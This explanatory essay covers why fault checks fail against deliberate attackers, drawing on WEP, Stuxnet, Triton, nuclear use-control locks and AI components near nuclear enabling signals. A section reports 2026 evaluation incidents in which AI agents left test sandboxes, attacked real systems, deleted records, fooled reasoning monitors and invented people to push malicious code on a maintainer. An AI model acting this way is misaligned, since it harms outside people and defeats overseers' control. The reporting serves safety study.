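Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was part of the original 1997 standard for wireless networks. Its designers wanted to stop outsiders from reading messages, joining the network or altering data in transit. To catch alterations, the sender added a 32-bit checksum to each message and encrypted the two together. Such a checksum works well against radio noise, because a randomly garbled message passes the check only about once in 4.3 billion times.

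Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that the checksum did not protect messages against deliberate alteration. Computing the checksum required no secret, so anyone could do it. Altering a message also changed the correct checksum by an amount that depended only on the alteration.

A one-letter checksum is enough to show the problem. Suppose the check letter is A if the message has an even number of Bs, and B if the number is odd. The message A A B A B has two Bs, so its check letter is A. The sender encrypts all six letters by flipping some of them according to a secret key. A forger then flips the first letter and the check letter of the encrypted message. The receiver decrypts the message as B A B A B with the check letter B, which is correct for three Bs. The forger didn't need to know the key or the message to pass the check, but noise that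 flipped any single letter would always have failed it.

The standard specified 40-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying them all, and several manufacturers sold a version with 104-bit keys. Borisov and colleagues' attacks worked on both versions because they didn't require searching for the key.

Each WEP message also carried a 24-bit number meant to make its encryption different from the previous message's. A busy network would use up all of the roughly 17 million possible values in less than half a day, and the standard did not require receivers to reject a number they had seen before. Receivers also acknowledged some altered messages and ignored others, and each reaction could reveal one bit of the hidden text.

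Most wireless networks gave every user the same key, and Borisov and colleagues knew of graduate students who had extracted their network's key just to use an unsupported operating system. The students are an example of Spray and Cooper's "friendly fiddler", since they meant no harm but had a purpose that was enough to make them extract the key.

Some of the trouble came from good engineering habits. Network engineers learn to be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept, because this lets imperfect equipment communicate. Borisov and colleagues warn that this tolerance also gives an attacker more freedom. A stronglink, by contrast, jams at the first wrong event.

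The replacement standards added a keyed tag and made receivers check message numbers. The first repair had to run on equipment that people already owned, which could compute only a weak tag with about 20 bits of security. Its designers compensated by limiting how often a forger could guess. After a failed check, the network had to change its keys, and it could do so only once a minute. At one guess a minute, a forger would succeed about once a year (2^19 minutes is 364 days), compared with about once every nine minutes at a thousand guesses a second. A permanent replacement with a much stronger tag followed in 2004.

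### Valid commands at an enrichment plant

Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs what it was meant to do from its code and the plant's design. Iran never got these obsolete centrifuges to run reliably, so it built a protection system that kept the plant running when some of them broke. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it and engineers replaced it. If several failed close together and the gas pressure rose, another valve released the excess gas.

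This works for centrifuges that fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons. But a single controller could operate the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges, and the earliest known version of Stuxnet took over that controller. During an attack, it repeatedly fed the controller's normal program a 21-second recording of ordinary readings, which also appeared on the control room screens.

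Meanwhile, the valves received properly formed commands from the correct controller. A keyed tag on the line between controller and valve would not have helped, because the controller would have held the key. The false premise was that the readings came from the plant. The automatic protection and the human operators both relied on those readings, so one deception disabled both.

Sabotage was also easier to hide at Natanz because the staff expected centrifuges to break. Langner points out that failed centrifuges appeared as grey dots on the monitoring screens, and that the dots are visible even in official press photographs from 2008.

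The constant breakdowns also make the damage hard to measure. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet could have caused the losses, which exceeded the usual breakage. Three years later Langner still called the outcome unclear, because outsiders didn't know how many controllers Stuxnet had infected and the problems could in theory have had another cause.

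The plant had two defenses that were in principle suited to stopping a deliberate attack. Its control network had no connection to the outside, and Windows computers use digital certificates to check where software comes from. According to Communications of the ACM, Stuxnet supposedly entered the network on a contractor's USB stick, and it carried two stolen certificates. The network's isolation did not cover what people carried in, and the certificate check could not tell whether a thief or the owner was using a certificate.

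The usual advice after Stuxnet was to disconnect networks, run antivirus software and install security patches. Langner thought this advice showed that people had not understood the attack. None of those measures lets an operator check whether a reading is true. The operator would need a measurement that reaches the control room without passing through the controller.

### An intruder in the safety controllers

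Many industrial plants have a *safety instrumented system*, which monitors critical equipment separately from the ordinary controls. It shuts the equipment down automatically when a reading passes a safe limit, according to Dark Reading's *TRITON Attacker Disrupts ICS Operations, While Botching Attempt to Cause Physical Damage*. Engineers rate these systems on four "safety integrity levels", based on how often they would fail when needed. At the third level, the allowed failure rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 demands, and the calculation counts random hardware faults.

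In December 2017, security researchers disclosed that an intruder had used malicious software, which they named Triton, to tamper with Triconex safety controllers at a plant in the Middle East. These controllers run the same program on three processors and take a majority vote. If each processor fails independently once in 1,000 times, the chance that two or more fail together is about three in a million. But the vote gives no protection if someone installs the same altered program on all three, because they will then produce the same output.

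The intruder had gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that some of the controllers then shut the process down safely, because a check comparing the program code on the redundant processors had failed. The security company Mandiant investigated and concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruder was working toward physical damage and had stopped the plant by accident, according to its assessment quoted in The Washington Times (2017).

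A check against faults interrupted a deliberate attack because the intruder made a mistake that looked like a fault. That is a fair point in the design's favor, but it would be unwise to rely on it, since an intruder whose code matched on every processor would probably have passed the check.

The shutdown is also the reason anyone investigated. If the intruder had been more careful, there might be no case report, so published cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. In 2019 Mandiant's researchers found the same attacker at a second facility (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, 2019).

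Some of the advice that followed concerned the controllers' physical key switch, which has a "program" position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators to set up an alarm for whenever the switch is in that position, and otherwise to remove the key and lock it away. A remote intruder may know everything about the software and still be unable to turn the key. Spray and Cooper had the same idea when they asked designers to keep the pattern in an item separate from the weapon system. The Centre also advised against connecting a laptop to the safety network if it had been on any other network, unless someone had cleaned it first.

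### What safety standards now require

The 2010 edition of the European railway standard EN 50159 bases the protection required for a signaling link on who could access it. If the link is closed and its users are known, defenses against faults, such as checksums and sequence numbers, are enough. If unauthorized access is possible, the standard requires cryptographic protection.

EN 50159 lists seven things that can happen to a message: repetition, deletion, insertion, reordering, corruption, delay and masquerade. A fault can cause any of the first six, but masquerade means someone has made a false message look genuine.

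IEC 61511 is the relevant standard for plants like the one Triton hit. Since its second edition in 2016, it has required a security risk assessment of the safety system, covering deliberate attacks as well as human error. Engineers can look up how often a valve or a processor fails, but no comparable table exists for intruders, so the assessment can't simply add another number to the failure calculation. The second edition came out before Triton became public, and a new clause doesn't by itself protect equipment already in service.

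Under both standards, the designer considers who or what might be sending before choosing a protection. WEP's designers chose a fault detector for a radio link that anyone in range could transmit on, which the railway rule would not have allowed.

### AI agents that left their exercises

Developers use exercises on simulated networks to test how well AI models can attack computers. In a typical exercise, the model must find text hidden on a fictional target. The safeguard is isolation, so the model may take any action because it cannot reach real systems.

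On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later. In August it found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. In all four incidents, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

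The table follows Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | What its written reasoning said about the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Part of a complete replica of the internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on realizing they were real |
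| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort the task |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuing the task.

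Anthropic bases this partly on experiments with the Mythos 5 record. Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 percent of its steps. In another test, researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and added stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but its actions hardly changed.

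Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet worked better. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Researchers also tried reminding it to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Such an instruction has some effect but is far from a barrier, because the effect weakens within a few turns.

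Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. To judge whether an agent is safe near a real system, a designer therefore has to find out what the agent will accept as permission, as well as whether it can tell a real system from a fake one.

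Anthropic also ran its monitoring tools on the old records, and its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. Monitors that evaluated the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The supervisors at Natanz also relied on information from the system they were overseeing.

Anthropic searched some 481 million records and found no further incident as severe. That is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but dividing the seven bad runs by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because most of those runs gave the model no open connection to misuse. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment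 was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for real systems.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It has since tightened its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set conditions for outside partners. Its own tests now include, for the first time, exercises with no legitimate solution. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's August post, also covers a separate British incident.

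### A test with the internet left open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

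In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone; according to AISI, they did it to finish the task. Faulty instructions had made some runs look unsolvable by legitimate means, much like the coding tasks with contradictory tests, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave the wider internet alone, because it had not previously thought this necessary.

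These figures are the closest this section comes to a failure rate. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, or 21 percent, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Some of the nine are therefore arguably better counted as one event. The link between runs might be the greater safety concern, because separate runs are supposed to start from nothing.

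AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up odd traffic. AISI stopped every run within about an hour. It now requires a justification for internet access and is building monitors that can block an agent during a test.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out this sort of unsanctioned attack on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models, though only in simulations. Anthropic had found in its own replication that its newer models did so less often than its older ones.

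### What the agents are now able to do

A tendency to leave the exercise matters more in a model that is good at breaking into systems. In an AISI test in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

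On December 1, AISI published results for a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

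Twelve successes in twelve independent runs give 95 percent confidence that the model's success rate on this network is at least 78 percent. It is far easier to show by testing that a source can usually get through than that it almost never will, and Brewer's 700 tests were for the harder task.

The result applies to one small network, and the conditions favored the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections, and that no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. AISI regards the result as a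 conservative estimate of what the models can do.

This time AISI had turned off internet access. But a misconfigured router inside the simulation let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a step AISI had meant to require.

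## How nuclear practice dealt with people who could send the signal

The people responsible for US nuclear weapons knew that someone might send a correct signal without authority, and they did not expect the unique signal to prevent this. They treated accidents as a safety problem and deliberate misuse as a use control problem, with separate rules and hardware for each.

The pattern of a unique signal, which is a safety feature, can be public, but the codes and designs of use-control devices are secret because a thief could use them.

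Both concerns apply at the operator's console. The seals and indicators that Spray and Cooper recommend there are meant only for the "friendly fiddler". A broken seal shows the next shift that somebody has touched the equipment, but it does not stop a person who means to arm the weapon and doesn't care who finds out.

### Separate standards for accidents and deliberate acts

Officials call the combination of safety, security and control *surety*. The Department of Defense has four surety standards, which date from 1960. *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) covers accidents in one standard and deliberate acts in the next, with the word "deliberate" in capitals. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains the current wording. The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, has its own six standards in *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety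 Program* (2026).

| | Accidents and mistakes | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | No nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned; no inadvertent arming, launch or release | No deliberate arming, launch or release without orders; no unauthorized access or action that could lead to one, or to the loss of a weapon |
| Department of Energy | Two independent measures against every credible route to an unintended detonation | Measures against unauthorized access, damage, misuse, theft and malevolent acts |

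The Department of Energy is much more exact about accidents. Its order requires two independent measures against each credible accident, but gives no such number for malevolent acts. New weapons "must" have features that prevent a detonation in an accident, while they "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorized use. The one-in-a-million limit for accidents is still in force. Use-control features have to prevent an unauthorized detonation or delay it, and the public text gives no probability for either. (A classified attachment contains further requirements.)

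Part of the reason is practical. Engineers can burn a switch and record how it fails, but tests are a less reliable guide to what a thief will do, because a thief who fails may come back with a better plan.

Whether an act counts as an accident depends on malice rather than intent. The Department of Energy includes an "unauthorized (non-malevolent) act" among the events that its two accident measures must stop. A technician who skips a step to save time acts on purpose, but the rules treat the result as an accident. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it places some goal-directed sources in the accident category, where engineers are used to basing their calculations on undirected ones.

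The Department of Defense revised its standards in December 2024 because newer weapon systems rely more on digital technology. The department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* quotes an official who said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The standard on unauthorized access now covers actions "by physical or digital means", and the department's definition of digital means includes any hardware or software that handles data. The changes were to take effect only after the armed services had revised their own rules. The Air Force issued a new policy under the department's instruction in January 2026 (Department of the Air Force, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety*, 2026).

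A separate Department of Energy order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), deals mainly with malevolent acts. It requires contractors to guard against malicious content in the parts they buy and to assess whether anyone has corrupted a weapon's components or codes. An accident analysis has no equivalent of either task, because accidents do not involve someone planting a faulty part in advance.

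### Coded locks

The first locks on nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997). On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy signed a memorandum that led to their electronic successors, called *permissive action links*. According to a message quoted in Karn's *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), the memorandum was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO" and endorsed a proposal from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

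Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the history of the locks on nuclear weapons, lists the groups they were meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, US troops acting on their own or under pressure, and US allies. Concern about allies was the original reason for the locks. The United States had stationed weapons in Europe, some of them for use by allied forces, and an ally might have wanted to use one without American consent.

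Everyone on Bellovin's list is a goal-directed source, and some would have had the weapon, trained crews and manuals. A public pattern would not have stopped them. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters a secret code, which the crew does not normally have. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a similar arrangement for long-range missiles and bombers, whose crews need an outside code to launch a missile or arm a bomb. An operator who knows the unique signal can therefore send the right pattern but still needs a code that only a higher authority can supply.

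Later versions of the locks shut the user out after a limited number of tries, so a thief cannot try every code. The limit also applies to a nervous crew with a genuine order, so the designer has to allow for some mistakes.

Use control also depends on keeping codes secret and changing them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the codes usually change on a regular schedule, so an old copy stops working. The pattern of a unique signal, however, is normally built into the steel teeth of the stronglink and stays the same until the switch is replaced.

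### The second person

The *two-person rule* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense requires each to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. Some coded locks apply the same principle by requiring two different codes, so no one person can open them.

Two people, like a pair of stronglinks, protect a weapon well only if they are unlikely to fail together. But one person can persuade, deceive or threaten the other, and a forged order can mislead both at once.

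Screening is meant to lower the chance that either person is unreliable. Before people work with nuclear weapons, officials investigate their backgrounds, review their medical fitness and interview them. Supervisors watch for signs of trouble while they do the work.

The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 information from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category of secret information about how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation. The rule would be unnecessary if accidents were the only danger, because knowing how a weapon might fail in a fire does not make a fire more likely.

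### Resistance and workarounds

The locks made it harder to ensure that a weapon would always work when its use was authorized, and some officers disliked them for that reason. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, describes political opposition from senior generals who thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order to install the locks as a sign that he distrusted the military.

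In a well-known 2004 account, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with other use controls. Blair's story is therefore weak evidence about permissive action links, even if it is true.

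The political scientist Scott Sagan describes a better-documented case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, four months after Kennedy's memorandum, the Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. According to Sagan, personnel there worked around launch safeguards so they could fire the missiles without the independent check the design required. They seem to have wanted to be ready for a genuine order, and there is no sign that they planned to launch without one. But for a time the missiles lacked a protection that officials elsewhere believed they had.

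### Keyboards that shortened the signal

Well-meaning people also weakened the unique signal, most of them while designing equipment. The signal is awkward to enter by hand because a modern weapon may need two patterns of 24 events each. An operator who pressed a key for every event would have to make 48 correct keystrokes in a row, which Spray and Cooper concede is impractical. They wanted the operator to insert a separate component that contained the pattern, such as a memory key. But aircraft and control consoles already had keyboards, and designers outside Sandia wanted to use them.

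One design replaced a pattern of 47 events with eight keystrokes. Each keystroke stood for a group of events, and equipment further down the line turned the keystrokes back into the 47 events. The designers calculated that an accident would produce the right entry about two times in ten billion, assuming that each keystroke was an independent, equally likely choice among 16 keys.

Cooper replaced that assumption with another that seemed just as plausible, that a fault involved only the keys in use and that some of them were more likely than others to follow one another. The chance rose to 3.7 in 1,000, more than ten million times higher and nearly four times the limit for a whole safety subsystem. Cooper does not claim that the second figure is right either, but it shows that the first depended almost entirely on an assumption about how faults behave. The unique signal was meant to make such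 assumptions unnecessary. Perry D'Antonio, another Sandia engineer, asked the analysts whether adding many more unused keys around the keyboard would make it safer still.

Sandia's method for judging patterns gives an even worse result. In the eight-keystroke entry, every key but one is always followed by the same next key. The exception is followed by two different keys, once each. A source that reproduced these frequencies and started in the right place would produce the entry with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or one in four. For a well-designed pattern of 24 events, the same method gives about 12 in 100 million.

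Shortening the signal also gave the stronglink fewer chances to jam. There are about 141 trillion sequences of 47 events, but eight keystrokes with 16 choices each allow only 4.3 billion entries. Spray and Cooper point out that a simple alternating signal (A B A B...) has too many changes for eight keystrokes to represent. If damaged equipment sent that signal straight to the stronglink, the switch would lock safely, but if the same damage occurred before the keyboard's converter, the converter could never output the signal. Only about 2 percent of the possible entries would produce 47 events, and some of the others could leave the switch partly advanced instead of jammed.

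In the design that compressed 48 events into five keystrokes, 3,125 of the 100,000 possible five-digit entries would have worked. A fault that entered five random digits would have had a 3.1% chance of success, about 31 times the one-in-a-thousand goal for a single subsystem. The 48 events also formed two patterns, one for each of the weapon's stronglinks, so a single working entry would have opened both.

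As an extreme case, suppose a lock needs twelve correct steps and its owner installs a button that sends all twelve. The lock still rejects every wrong sequence, but an accident can now open it just by pressing the button. The keyboard designs had a milder form of this problem. The two stronglinks needed 48 two-way choices. The operator's entry settled the equivalent of five and the equipment supplied the other 43, so an accident could produce most of the pattern just by triggering the equipment.

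### Extra checks that added nothing

When equipment did not meet Sandia's requirements, some contractors tried to fix it by adding tests. Cooper describes three such proposals, all with the same flaw. In a typical one, software made 429 checks, including whether a switch was in the right position and whether the message had the right address, before it passed any event to the stronglink. The designers reasoned that the probability of random results passing all 429 was (1/2)^429, or about 7 in 10^130.

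But the software reported the result of every check through the same bit. If damage fixed that bit at "passed", all 429 checks would succeed. The chance of passing them all was therefore about as high as the chance of that single fault, which nobody had calculated. An estimate as small as 7 in 10^130 is a reason for suspicion, because something the designers left out will almost always be more likely.

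Cooper calls the designers "well meaning" and gives two reasons for their mistakes. The formal safety requirement applied to the weapon, so nobody had required this equipment to be safe in an accident. The designs were also so complicated that their weaknesses were hard to see. Sandia had no systematic way to find these weaknesses. Its engineers worked through each procedure from scratch, and their success depended on finding the flaw before the designers had committed to the design.

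Cooper worked for Sandia, whose rules these designs broke, and he presents little of the designers' side. But the count of 3,125 working entries follows from the procedure itself, so his affiliation does not affect it. Sandia's own area of responsibility also had mistakes. A stronglink proposed around 1990, which never went into use, made each event depend on earlier ones in a way that roughly quadrupled the calculated chance of an accidental match.

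### Real signals in training and tests

Natural events are very unlikely to reproduce the pattern, but people routinely put structured, valid-looking signals into equipment, usually because their work requires it. Crews have to practice, and technicians have to check that a signal can get through.

Sandia bars real unique signals from routine training and testing, and Cooper explains why erasing the signal afterward is not enough. The test equipment may fail to start the erasure, and the person who should check the memory may forget. Some memory devices also tend to return to the data they held last or most often, even types that are supposed to lose their contents when the power goes off. A power surge or a burst of radiation could also bring back old data. If a crew practiced with the real pattern every week, a disturbed memory would be most likely to return to that pattern.

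Spray and Cooper suggest replacing the real pattern in tests with a pair of deliberately simple signals, in which every A in one is a B in the other. Testing with the pair is safer, and it also shows that the system can send either type of event at every position, which a single test with the real pattern would not show.

Crews cannot always practice with something that looks different from the real thing, because people training to recognize a missile attack need data that resemble one. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programs for Congress, reported in 1981 that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off before officers concluded that the alarm was false.

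The data were well formed and described a plausible attack, so checksums or better resistance to noise would not have caught the error. Officers recognized it when they checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles. The operators at Natanz had no such independent source when Stuxnet replayed old readings to them. After the false alarm, NORAD built a separate test facility so that test data no longer had to run on the computers used to detect real attacks.

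Unique signals and coded locks played no part in the false alarm, and they would not have helped if leaders had believed it. The president could have given a genuine launch order. Crews would then have received the right codes and entered the right patterns, and every device between them and the weapons would have worked as designed.

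## AI components between the launch decision and the enabling signal

The enabling-signal path runs from an authorized decision to use a nuclear weapon to the arrival of the unique signal at the stronglink. A crew receives an order, checks that it is genuine and enters the pattern at a console, and a channel carries the signal to the weapon. Warning systems and advisers shape the decision before the path begins. Engineers could put an AI component at any of these points, and what could go wrong depends heavily on where they put it.

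Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia, and M. Nina Miller surveyed possible uses of AI in nuclear weapon systems in 2021 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group. They focused on command and control and on delivery vehicles that steer themselves, and urged research into fail-safe designs for such high-consequence uses.

Since then, AI seems to have entered mainly in peripheral roles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early-warning systems as already semi-automated in detecting and tracking missile launches. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Defense Department is working on AI for the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, but describes nuclear uses as "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

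Public sources contain little information about AI near the unique signal itself, but Sandia's rules for the console and the channel are explicit enough to work out which components they would permit.

| Point | What an AI component could do there | What it would put in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and advice | Combine sensor data, predict a launch, rank the options | Whether the decision rests on true information |
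| Human decision | Recommend an order, or infer one that nobody gave | Whether a correct signal traces back to a person |
| Authentication of the order | Check codes and relay messages | Whether only authorized people can produce a valid order |
| Operator's console | Guide the crew, check entries, supply the pattern | Whether the pattern stays out of the system until someone inserts it |
| Channel | Repair, route or compress messages | Whether events travel singly, through equipment that lacks the pattern |
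| Stronglink | Judge whether an input is close enough to correct | Whether only one fixed pattern opens the switch |

The last row is the least plausible. In Spray and Cooper's design, only the stronglink and the device where the operator inserts the pattern need to behave predictably in a crash. A switch that used a learned model to classify its inputs would need testing in every kind of fire and collision, which the unique signal is meant to avoid.

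A program that held the secret codes for authenticating orders could validate an order nobody gave. Engineers can limit this danger with digital signatures, because a program that only checks signatures needs only a public key and cannot sign orders. An AI could also judge whether a properly signed order made sense in the circumstances. That might catch an order from someone with stolen codes, but it would let the AI stop a genuine one.

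### Three rules for the channel

Spray and Cooper set three rules for everything between the operator's input device and the stronglink:

- Send each event separately.
- Store no knowledge of the pattern.
- Treat every event alike.

A channel that follows these rules never contains more than one event at a time. Spray and Cooper call it a "no knowledge" channel. A computer in this channel may do little more than turn a voltage pulse into a digital message, or the reverse. It may not count the events or look back at earlier ones.

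A program that learns from its traffic would break all three rules. Suppose engineers add one to repair damaged messages on a noisy line. Good repair relies on context, just as a reader fills in a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the program must hold several events at once. When it learns which event tends to come next, it is learning the pattern. It will also treat the twelfth event differently from the first, because it can use the eleven earlier events.

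If the program had learned a 24-event pattern well enough to fill in each unreadable event correctly 99 percent of the time, it would turn a completely unreadable input into the correct pattern with probability 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. Coin tosses would produce the pattern about 6 times in 100 million. Better performance in normal use makes the program more dangerous in an accident, so the usual measure of quality is misleading here.

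Practicing with a different signal would not solve the problem. Crews send practice signals far more often than the real pattern, which they may never send. A program that learned from this traffic would treat the practice signal as the more likely one and might "correct" a real signal to match it. The stronglink would then jam even though the order was real.

### What would have to change if the pattern changed?

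Spray and Cooper use this question to find hidden copies. It is easy to answer for a wire, where nothing would have to change, and for a table of corrections, where the entries would. It is harder to answer for a trained program, because the numbers it learned might have to change, but nobody can tell this by reading them.

Engineers could test whether the program had stored anything about the pattern by training two copies on traffic with different patterns, then feeding both the same damaged messages. If the copies responded differently, the program would have stored something about the pattern. Matching responses would not rule this out, because the copies might still respond differently to messages the engineers hadn't tried.

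A program that keeps learning after installation is worse still, because the certificate applies to the version engineers tested, and a month later the aircraft carries a different one. Memory is a problem even in a program that doesn't learn. If a real signal has ever passed through, a log of recent messages kept to help technicians find faults contains a copy of the pattern.

A fixed component without memory could come much closer to passing. Its learned parameters never change, and it erases everything between events. For each event, it receives one message x and outputs an A or a B. That output is always f(x), where f is the component's rule, regardless of what came before.

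If an accident sends such a component a stream of independent messages with a constant bias, its outputs are also independent and have a constant bias. A balanced pattern therefore still limits the chance of an accidental match to about 6 in 100 million, the same as for fair coin tosses. This limit holds even if the component misreads some messages, though its mistakes could stop a genuine signal.

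Lack of memory is still not quite enough, because the rule f may itself contain a copy of the pattern. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible forms, and f assigns an A or a B to each. Damaged equipment might count upward, sending message 1, then 2, then 3. If f happened to assign the right letters to those messages, counting would produce the pattern. A trained program is unlikely to have exactly this flaw, but a safety engineer would have to rule it out.

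Spray and Cooper avoid the problem with very simple rules. One is to let a single chosen bit decide between A and B and ignore the rest of the message. An engineer can check such a rule by reading it or by trying all 65,536 messages. Neither check is possible for a language model, which would have 10^400 possible inputs if it accepted 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

An AI component that satisfied all three rules would therefore only sort single messages into two groups. A few lines of ordinary code already do this, which is a good reason not to put an AI component there.

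AI could be more useful for detecting faults, if engineers limit the information it holds. In some aircraft systems, a memory in the weapon stores the events until release so that the crew can cancel. The crew needs to know whether this memory is in its safe state. Spray and Cooper point out that a stored copy of the enabling pattern is a hazard, but a stored copy of the safe contents is not. A monitoring program could therefore store only the safe contents and report either "safe" or "not known to be safe".

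In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, Cooper approves of such checks when engineers use them properly, but warns that they can otherwise create complacency. Engineers tend to analyze them with methods suited to normal operation, some of which give misleading results for accidents.

### Keeping the pattern out of the console

The console must not store a copy of the pattern. The whole pattern must also stay on a separate item, such as a card or a memory key, until the crew intends to use the weapon. The card reader passes on one event at a time and cannot produce the pattern by itself.

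An AI assistant at the console, like the card reader, would have to contain no copy of the enabling signal's pattern. This is harder to ensure for a general-purpose model. The pattern is usually unclassified, so a model could have learned it in training from a manual or a maintenance record, and would still have it after the card was removed from the cockpit. The assistant could also get a copy through a camera that let it see the crew's work.

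Spray and Cooper reject using any software guard to block accidental entries in an accident, because the damage that causes such an entry may also disable the guard. This applies to an AI that watches the console and blocks any entry that looks accidental, which engineers might prefer as a use of AI. Cooper also gives extra software checks no credit in a crash. If the signal has a one in 40,000 chance of an accidental match, the chance assumed with the guard is still one in 40,000.

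The guard might well be worth having in normal operation, when a tired operator may reach for the wrong card, but it can't count toward meeting the one-in-a-million limit.

### When a machine infers intent

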